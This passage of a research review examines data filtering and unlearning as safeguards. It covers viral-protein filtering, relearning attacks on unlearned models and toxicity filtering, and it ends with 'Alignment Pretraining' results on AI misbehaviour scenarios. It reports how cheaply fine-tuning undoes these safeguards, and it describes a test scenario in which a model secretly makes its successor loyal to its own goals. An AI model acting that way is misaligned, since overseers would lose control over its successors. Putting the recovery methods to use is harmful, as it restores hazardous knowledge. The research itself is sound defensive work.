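| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An added loss of 0.173 means the filtered model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability, on average, than the unfiltered model did. The broadest filter raised the added loss at that size to about 0.26. Only the two largest models did clearly worse on mutations. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008 at any size.

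The filtered models improved with size, but more slowly on viral proteins than the unfiltered ones. Between the smallest and largest models, agreement on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, the two sets of models improved by almost exactly the same amount. A third test, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds, showed a similar pattern. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points and raised it slightly on others.

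Broader filters had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but raised loss only 1.6 times as much.

The effect behind these averages was very uneven across viruses. At 3 billion parameters, a single virus family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the added loss but less than a fifth of the viral test sequences. It was also the only family for which the team could be confident that mutation predictions got worse. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so their performance had the most room to fall there. At 650 million parameters, viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens accounted for only about 5% of the added loss. A developer who looked only at the average would overestimate the filter's effect on these dangerous viruses.

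### Recovery for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. Even the largest model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart after 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor, which cost $47 to $79. Doing the same for the 650-million-parameter model cost about $15. The fine-tuning slightly worsened predictions for non-viral proteins, but this loss was far smaller than the gain for viral ones.

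O'Brien and colleagues argued that assembling good data would be the hard part of such an attack. That argument is much weaker for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, already labeled by species.

Some of the lost ability also came back without any viral data. Fine-tuning a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its agreement on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. This probably worked because many mutations damage proteins in the same way whatever organism they come from. The unfiltered model also improved when fine-tuned on the same measurements, so the filtered model stayed behind. In *Deep Ignorance*, harmless fine-tuning did not restore the language models' lost ability.

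Developers of biological models already use this kind of filter. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, this weakened Evo 2's predictions for human viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the version they released openly. Maiwald and colleagues report that this substantially worsened its predictions for viral mutations but had little effect on those for other mutations.

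Researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses by fine-tuning it on the genomes that were filtered out. But outsiders can't tell how much of the lost ability this recovered, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. The ESM-2 experiment makes that comparison for another kind of model, and its result is discouraging for developers who rely on filtering alone.

### Do larger models take longer to restore?

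Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up with unfiltered ones, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the tokens a model needs to recover as a share of its pretraining tokens. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, while every protein model trained on the same 315 billion tokens. Suppose a model ten times larger needs twice as many tokens to recover. Its share is a fifth of the smaller model's if its pretraining was also ten times longer, but double if its pretraining was the same length.

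The underlying token counts are more informative, and for proteins they can be calculated from the compute the team reports. The table shows results for the broadest filter and the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Tokens needed to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | Under 0.13 billion | Under 0.05% |
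| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% |

The number of tokens needed to restore the model rose clearly up to 650 million parameters. Above that size the ranges overlap, so on this measure the largest model may have needed no more tokens than the next largest. Restoring it still took more compute, because each token takes about four times as much. For mutation predictions, the number of tokens kept rising.

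In medical text, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering hardly rises with model size. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters as a baseline for their own method. After document filtering, the smallest model needed 130,000 tokens of medical articles to match an unfiltered model's loss, and the largest needed 100,000. Pretraining was about nine times longer for the largest model, so the number fell roughly twelvefold as a share of pretraining tokens. After token filtering, the number rose from 160,000 to 230,000, partly because Glarou and Jaggi filtered more heavily at the largest size, but the share still fell about sixfold.

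The size of the gap that filtering creates may explain the rest of the disagreement. Larger models learn more from each token of fine-tuning, but in the protein experiment filtering also left them further behind, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the second effect outweighed the first. In the experiment by Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering raised the loss on medical questions by about the same amount at every size, so larger models should need fewer tokens to recover. The compute slowdown can still grow with model size, because a fixed gap in loss takes more compute to close as models improve.

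A hundred thousand tokens, about the length of a novel, is far less than the 305 million that failed to restore the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with exam questions, while the medical experiments measured how well a model predicted new medical articles. That depends partly on style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly. The unfiltered model also had no fine-tuning on medical articles, so the filtered one could match its loss while having less medical knowledge. These token counts are better for comparing sizes and methods than for estimating what an attacker would need.

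### From small models to frontier models

These experiments establish at most a trend among small models. Training the largest medical model took roughly 4 × 10²⁰ calculations. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for pretraining a frontier model, more than a million times as many.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested filtering on language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They filtered out virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, which are closer to the real concern than general medicine. They too found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small elsewhere.

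The trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that slip past the filter, are supplied in a prompt, or are found with a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

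Labeling is another obstacle, because a developer building the most capable model yet has no stronger model to label its data. Rathi and Radford relied on Claude models that knew far more medicine than the models they were training. Encouragingly, when they trained a token classifier on labels from a much weaker one, it became more accurate than its teacher, although a document classifier trained in the same way became less accurate.

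Medicine and viral proteins may also be unusually easy to separate from other data. Medicine has its own vocabulary and journals, and protein databases list the species each protein comes from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviors. Developers mostly want to remove a small, dangerous part of a subject and keep the rest. Neither team tried the equivalent in the medical experiments, which would be to remove one branch of medicine and keep the branches closest to it.

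### When unfiltered data win

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues reported that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter web text at all. This seems to contradict the findings above. They took a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half the text by requiring a few common English words, and the strictest kept only the 2.1% that looked most like high-quality writing. They trained models of several sizes on each version, often for many passes, and measured loss on cleaner text such as educational pages.

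The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, always did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample once they had trained for long enough. Adding pages with their words in random order, up to twice the amount of the original text, eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model. Shuffled pages still show which words appear together, such as "Paris" and "France" on a page about France.

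Mohri and colleagues find that large models learn useful things from text that developers usually throw away. Their finding concerns quality filters, which developers use to make a model better at everything. A quality filter fails if it deletes text that would have improved the model, but a safety filter is meant to delete text that would have improved the model on at least one subject. The finding therefore gives no reason to think that a model could learn virology without virology papers.

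In the medical and protein experiments, removing data did little harm to the models' performance on permitted subjects, but those models weren't short of text. A developer who has used up the available web text can't replace what a filter removes, so every harmless page it deletes leaves less to train on. That strengthens the case for filtering tokens instead of documents.

Frontier models are still some way from the point where unfiltered data works better than filtered data. With the 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered data overtook data from a standard filter after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Extending this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that the crossover would take about 10³⁰ calculations, some 2,000 times the estimate for current frontier models. This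 extrapolates far beyond the samples they tested and considers only one filter. Those samples also contained fewer duplicates than a whole crawl would, and the researchers didn't test what happens after fine-tuning.

If large models can learn from pages of shuffled words, as in the junk experiment, they may also learn from the fragments of a hazardous subject that a safety filter misses, though nobody has tested this directly. Training on everything would also bring back the leaks that deduplication and scrubbing reduce, and the extra passes that let unfiltered data outperform filtered data would make those leaks worse.

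## Removing knowledge after training instead

Filtering only works on data that a developer knows to remove before training starts. After release, a developer may discover that a model contains dangerous information, or people may ask for their personal details to be deleted. Wei and colleagues note that European Union law gives people a right to have their data erased, and California has a similar law. Retraining on cleaned data would solve the problem, but few companies could afford a new training run for every request. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by changing the finished model.

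### What counts as forgetting

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual standard that an unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one retrained without the unwanted data. A model trained on filtered data is therefore the natural benchmark for unlearning, as long as the filter caught everything.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define success by what remains in the weights. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, training would have produced slightly different weights. After successful unlearning, the weights should contain no trace of which answer was true. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, then

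I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Researchers can't calculate it directly for a large model, so they test whether they can recover the fact.

A model can behave as if it had forgotten something without meeting this standard. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the English one, until the two agreed almost perfectly on text in both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster because its weights still held some of the language.

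### Three ways to unlearn

The main methods all fine-tune the trained model on two sets of text. The forget set contains the unwanted material, and the retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should not change.

The simplest method raises the model's loss on the forget set. Ordinary training makes the correct next token more probable, and this does the reverse. Loss has no upper limit, so the process can go on until it damages the whole model. Developers therefore combine it with ordinary training on the retain set and minimize

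L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

A larger α protects the model's other abilities better but weakens the unlearning.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which the makers of the WMDP exam introduced along with it, changes the model's activations instead. These are the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token as the text passes through its layers. RMU picks a random direction u and trains some of the layers to move the activation h of every token in the forget set towards a fixed multiple of u:

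L = Σ ‖h − c × u‖² + a penalty for changing activations on the retain set

The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the hazardous text was about, so they can't work out an answer.

Circuit breaking also changes activations, but without a fixed target. It trains the model until the new activation for a piece of hazardous text is perpendicular to the original one. If the original activation were (3, 4), then (4, −3) would be perpendicular to it, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. As in RMU, a second term keeps activations on ordinary text close to their old values.

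None of these objectives measures whether a fact is still in the weights. A model can satisfy all of them by learning to disrupt its own processing whenever the subject comes up.

### Ten passages bring the knowledge back

Two experiments from 2024 suggested this is roughly what happens. Łucki and colleagues tested three versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model: one trained with RMU, one with NPO (a milder variant of raising the loss), and one with ordinary training to refuse hazardous questions. They then fine-tuned each version on ten passages from the retain set, which was chosen to exclude the hazardous material. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25% and the original model scored 64.4%.

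| Method | Before fine-tuning | After ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% |

Ten passages on other subjects can't teach a model hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived in the weights. With 1,000 passages, all three versions recovered fully. Łucki and colleagues also brought the RMU model back to 64.7% by altering its activations as it ran, without changing any weights. They conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does.

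The low scores before fine-tuning were already suspicious. Even the strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 40% on this exam, with help from clues in the answer choices. The models differ, but a score of 29.9% looks more like an inability to process the questions than ignorance of the facts.

Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes recovering old knowledge from learning new facts. They collected facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and divided them into five groups of 157. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five groups, retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. To check that the facts were independent, they trained a model on some invented birthdays and tested it on others. Its best score was 31%, not far above guessing.

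The team tried three unlearning methods: RMU, raising the model's loss on the targeted facts, and training it on false answers. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Counting only accuracy above chance would lower this figure, for example to about 80% if the original model scored 65%.

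Facts the team had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. The recovery rate for invented birthdays was below 35% after the team raised the loss or trained on false answers, but it stayed high after RMU. Researchers often test unlearning on invented facts added this way, which can make a method look more effective than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

### Harder to reverse

Newer methods do much better on Deeb and Roger's test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also offer an explanation for the earlier failures. A model's activations vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which reflect what many texts have in common. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the activations along those directions, and fine-tuning on similar text quickly changes them back. Using a simplified model of training, the team estimates how much of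 the change an attacker reverses along a direction with variance σ² after T steps:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

where c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. When the attacker has reversed 90% of the change along the first, only about 2% of the change along the second has been undone.

Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into minor directions. They combine this with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the training updates. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on a cleaned set of WMDP biology questions. MLP breaking is related to circuit breaking, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

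| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | Not applicable | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and the new method | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The best combination left the model close to guessing even after retraining, with almost no loss of general knowledge. That is a real change from 2024, although most of the improvement came from CIR. The further drop from 29.7% to 26.4% could be chance because the test had so few questions. The drop also depended on the settings. When the team subtracted two directions instead of eight, the model recovered to 36.7%, which is worse than with CIR alone.

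The test is also narrower than the attacks on filtered models. It detects hidden knowledge by retraining the model on other facts, whereas a real attacker could train it on the hazardous papers themselves. And there is no version of Llama 3.1 8B trained without those papers to show how a model without that knowledge would respond.

The results also depend on the attacker's settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares how unlearned models and a model trained only on the data to be kept respond to many versions of a fine-tuning attack. With one common training algorithm (SGD), the attack recovered nothing from any of the models, and with another (Adafactor) it ruined them all. Testing only with SGD would have made every unlearning method look robust.

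### RMU against filtered models

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford directly compared unlearning with filtering. They applied the unlearning method RMU to models trained on unfiltered text, using medical articles as the forget set and old books as the retain set. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss.

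At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. The paper's headline claim that filtering is ten times as robust as unlearning therefore applies only to token removal. The gap grew with model size.

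Before fine-tuning, the RMU model had a much higher loss on medical text than any of the filtered models, which made RMU look like the strongest protection. But its loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually. O'Brien and colleagues had seen the same contrast between circuit breaking and filtering.

The thirteenfold advantage may not be typical. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that token removal took almost nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical experiment and found that token removal took only about twice as much at 1.03 billion parameters. Their models were smaller and their filters removed different amounts of text, so it is unclear which ratio a developer should expect.

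### Deleting one biography among many

A deletion request usually concerns one person, so the model has to forget that person's details and keep everyone else's. Wei and colleagues tested this with the largest Hubble model that had trained on planted text. They tried to make it forget half of the invented biographies and book passages that each appeared 256 times in its training data, while keeping the rest. They used the matching model trained without planted text as the standard for success.

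RMU, circuit breaking and SatImp, a method that adjusts how strongly unlearning acts on different tokens, all failed to bring the model to the target, even with many settings for each. SatImp came closest. All three made the model worse on the marked items, but also on the biographies and passages it was supposed to keep. Setting the methods to preserve the neighboring items instead of general Wikipedia text did not solve the problem, and it made RMU and circuit breaking perform worse.

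These methods seem to weaken a model's knowledge of everything that resembles the target. That may be acceptable when the target is a whole subject, such as hazardous virology, but removing one person's birthplace is a poor response to a deletion request if it also removes other people's. Retraining without the person's biography is more precise, although the experiments on email addresses showed that even this can change what a model leaks about other people.

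### Distilling into a fresh model

If unlearning leaves knowledge in a model's weights, a developer can discard those weights and train a new model by distillation. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to reproduce another model's next-token probabilities. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled the unlearned model into a student that started with random weights. The student learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that those outputs no longer reveal.

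The researchers tested this on Korean and on multiplication and division, using models with about 100 million parameters. They attacked each model with 500 steps of fine-tuning at several learning rates and reported the result of the most successful attack. The students relearned much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data. The method worked less well when the initial unlearning had been poor.

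Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it. They mixed its weights, θ, with random noise, N:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ + α × β × N

α sets how much of the old weights is removed, from none at 0 to all at 1, and β sets the strength of the noise. The team then trained the damaged copy to match the unlearned model's outputs until it recovered its permitted abilities. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to restore but took more compute to repair. At its strongest, the method was as robust as filtering with perfect labels and used 60–80% of the compute of retraining.

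That saving is modest, but the method also needs far fewer labels. The team labeled only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it. A developer can also test the unlearned model before distilling it, while a filter's effect becomes clear only after pretraining. Many developers already distill large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so unlearning first would add little to their costs.

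The method worked less well on a more realistic task. Lee and colleagues used a mild version to remove the hazardous knowledge tested by the WMDP exam from Google's Gemma 2 2B. The model became harder to retrain on hazardous material but lost almost 5% on MMLU. Other methods had similar trade-offs. The researchers attribute the weaker result to too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original corpus.

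### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Gradient routing stores unwanted knowledge in a separate part of the model during pretraining so that it can be removed afterward. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested an improved version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They reserved a small share of the parameters in every layer. When the model trained on text labeled as unwanted, they updated only the reserved parameters. When it trained on text labeled as safe, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. Unlabeled text could update all the parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

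Gradient routing can tolerate labeling mistakes that would make filtering ineffective. In a test on children's stories in English and Spanish, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. Filtering quickly lost its effect as the number of unlabeled stories grew. With gradient routing, these stories still mostly updated the parameters reserved for Spanish, probably because those parameters already handled Spanish. Less knowledge leaked into the rest of the model in larger models, though the largest in that comparison had only 64 million parameters.

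The team then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The fine-tuning needed to restore the lost ability was:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
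| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Gradient routing | 92 million |

Gradient routing was therefore as hard to reverse as the strict filter, and it did less damage to knowledge of neighboring subjects for the same reduction in biology knowledge. It needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general performance. A developer could also keep the complete model for approved users. Roland and colleagues, who likewise confine knowledge of certain subjects to removable parts of a model, present this as a form of access control.

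Gradient routing doesn't help with a deletion request that arrives after training, because the developer must choose before training which knowledge to confine. An open-weight release must also leave out the parameters reserved for that knowledge, or anyone who downloads the model will have it.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, combines filtering with unlearning during training. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus, and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that raised the loss on the most medical of the removed documents. This adds only about 2% to the number of training steps.

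The table shows how many tokens of medical articles each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. Here RMU was applied on top of document filtering, which gave it an advantage it didn't have in Rathi and Radford's comparison.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering with RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
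| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, DETER took 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering and nine times as much as token filtering. It barely affected loss on general text, and it harmed performance on biology questions less than token filtering did. The advantage seems to come from timing, since RMU used the same amount of medical text after pretraining and added little.

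DETER's advantage was smaller on medical questions. As fine-tuning continued, the token-filtered model caught up with DETER on those questions, although both stayed harder to restore than the document-filtered model. Every model also returned to the unfiltered model's loss during the attacks. Even for DETER, this took only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the amount of text used in pretraining.

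## Removing toxic text and stories of misbehaving AI

The filters and unlearning methods described so far target information, such as a phone number or a laboratory technique. Developers also filter out toxic text to keep a model from insulting people, and researchers have tested whether removing stories about harmful AI systems makes a model less likely to act like them. Behavior is harder to remove than knowledge, because a model can't recall the result of an experiment it never read about but can still build an insult from ordinary words. The ability to make true statements also lets it make false ones. Filtering may also remove examples the model needs to recognize bad conduct.

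### Less toxic, but worse at spotting hate speech

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile. They scored each document with Perspective API, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be profane, insulting or threatening. For each cutoff score, they removed all documents above it and trained a new model.

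To measure toxic output, the team generated 25 continuations of each prompt and counted the prompts with at least one toxic continuation. They also fine-tuned each model to recognize hate speech. The table shows results for C4. The recognition scores come from the hardest of four tests, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Documents removed | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation | Recognizing hate speech |
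|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0.842 |
| Most toxic 5% | 81.1% | 40.3% | 0.839 |
| Most toxic 14% | 71.3% | 34.8% | 0.828 |
| Most toxic 24% | 65.2% | 30.0% | 0.819 |
| Most toxic 39% | 55.0% | 19.8% | 0.756 |
| Least toxic 8% | 87.8% | 49.6% | 0.857 |

Filtering clearly reduced toxic output, but even with the strictest filter, the model produced something toxic at least once in 25 attempts for more than half of the toxic prompts. Counting the worst of 25 attempts gives every model a high rate. If all toxic prompts were equally risky, the chance of a toxic result in a single attempt would have fallen from about 7% to 3%.

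Recognition fell only slightly until the last filtering step. Removing a quarter of the documents lowered the score by only 0.023, so a developer could use a moderate filter without losing much recognition. On two of the other three tests, even the strictest filter lowered the score by less than 0.02. It also lowered question-answering accuracy by 2.7% on average, though Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of training data may be the cause.

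The researchers used Perspective API both to filter the training data and to judge the output, so any abuse it misses can stay in the training data and go uncounted in the output. The scrubbing experiment by Lukas and colleagues also used one tool for both jobs.

Filtering for quality can also work against filtering for toxicity. Removing low-quality pages from C4 raised toxic output by 7% to 11%. This may be partly because well-written text includes novels, and books were the most profane and sexually explicit part of the Pile.

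### Adding 4chan to the training data

Most people use a model only after its developer has trained it further to behave well. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore studied how pretraining on toxic text affects this later training. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on a constant amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and varied how many posts they added from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and the researchers trained two models on each mixture.

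They expected toxic text to give the model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. A model represents many concepts as directions in its activations, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1, the team defines its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j other than i

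The value is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. If the toxicity direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the politics direction, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units along the politics direction, which may damage harmless answers.

In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a rare pattern became less entangled as the team added examples of it. In the language models, the team trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each model's attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. This does not measure entanglement directly. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate, on average, in the model trained with 25% 4chan data, and more of them were very accurate.

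The team then tried to reduce toxicity by steering and by preference training. Steering shifts the activations away from the toxic direction as the model runs, and preference training teaches the model to favor the better of two answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. The two toxicity columns use different prompts and a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the loss on ordinary text.

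| Training data | Later treatment | Toxicity, Toxigen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
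| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering or further training, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model, which agrees with Longpre and colleagues. After weak steering or preference training, it was less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same loss. The benefit was smaller with strong steering or ordinary fine-tuning. When both models were steered hard enough to reach a loss of almost 2.9, the 4chan model did better on one set of prompts and slightly worse on the other. After ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, it did only about two points better on each.

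Li and colleagues found that steered models became more toxic again when the share of 4chan data rose above 10%, and they say developers would have to find the best share by experiment. Their result also assumes that steering stays on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn steering off, and would then have a more toxic model than one trained without 4chan data.

### Safety Pretraining, one step at a time

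In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared filtering out harmful text with several ways of keeping it in a changed form. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and used classifiers to score each document's harmfulness from 0 to 5. The strictest filter kept only documents that scored 0.

They then replaced the removed text. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives a reason. The team also turned these dialogues into short moral lessons. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), describes the aim of the rewriting as keeping the factual content while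 presenting it as risky or inappropriate to act on.

Finally, the team inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text. When the finished model writes an answer, a program compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, according to the model's predictions.

All the models received the same safety training, which included examples of refusals. After that, even the model pretrained on raw data complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. But safety training is easy to undo by accident, so Maini and colleagues fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and tested it again.

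| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 23.0% |
| Warning tags and selective decoding added | 8.3% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse, raising the rate by five points. Some of that rise may be chance, but there is no sign that removing harmful text helped. The rewritten text lowered the rate by about ten points, and the refusal dialogues lowered it by another eight or nine. Maini and colleagues say the moral lessons brought the largest gain, but by their own figures that gain was the smallest, at two points. It would be five points using the 20.0% in the paper's text instead of the 23.0% in its chart.

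The tags were much more effective, and they worked best when introduced during pretraining. When tags were used only in the later safety training, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. But the final figure of 8.3% depends on the program that chooses between continuations, which someone with the weights can leave out.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trains the model to include this judgment in the text it writes. A small classifier labels every segment of the pretraining text as safe or unsafe, and the label follows the segment as a short reflection. A signal to stop also follows each unsafe segment. The developer adds the same reflections to the fine-tuning examples, so the finished model should judge its own answer as it writes and stop if the answer turns harmful. This method doesn't need a separate decoding program, though further fine-tuning without reflections might weaken the behavior.

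### Attacking the filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter had kept hazardous biology out of a model, investigated why filtering had so little effect here. They attacked two of the Safety Pretraining models, one trained on raw data and one on filtered data, and measured how often each complied with 250 harmful requests.

The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one to about 1,200 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts that included examples of an assistant complying. Circuit breaking protected both models well. In the biology experiment, by contrast, filtering had outlasted circuit breaking under fine-tuning.

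O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not against what they call propensities, such as being toxic or trying to comply with a harmful request. A few examples can show a model how to comply, because it only has to copy a style of response, but they can't supply the many facts of virology. This explanation fits both sets of experiments, but the researchers warn that models this small may not be representative. They also counted an answer as harmful partly based on how correct and specific it was, so the test did not fully separate a model's willingness to comply from its knowledge.

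### Removing stories about AI, or adding better ones

Text about AI systems could influence a model more directly. Developers usually tell a model that it is an AI assistant, and the model may draw on all the text about AI in its training data to predict what such an assistant would do. If most of that text describes AI systems that deceive and revolt, the model may behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

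Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used keyword lists to remove most text about AI and text that portrays other intelligent non-human beings negatively. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other documents. For two more models, they kept the web text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, describing AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

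The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The team kept the other 1,503 separate to see whether any effect carried over to new scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. Random guessing would give 50%. The last column gives the result on the covered scenarios after later training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

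| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | New scenarios | Covered scenarios, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% |
| Bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% |
| Good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% |
| Text about AI removed, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

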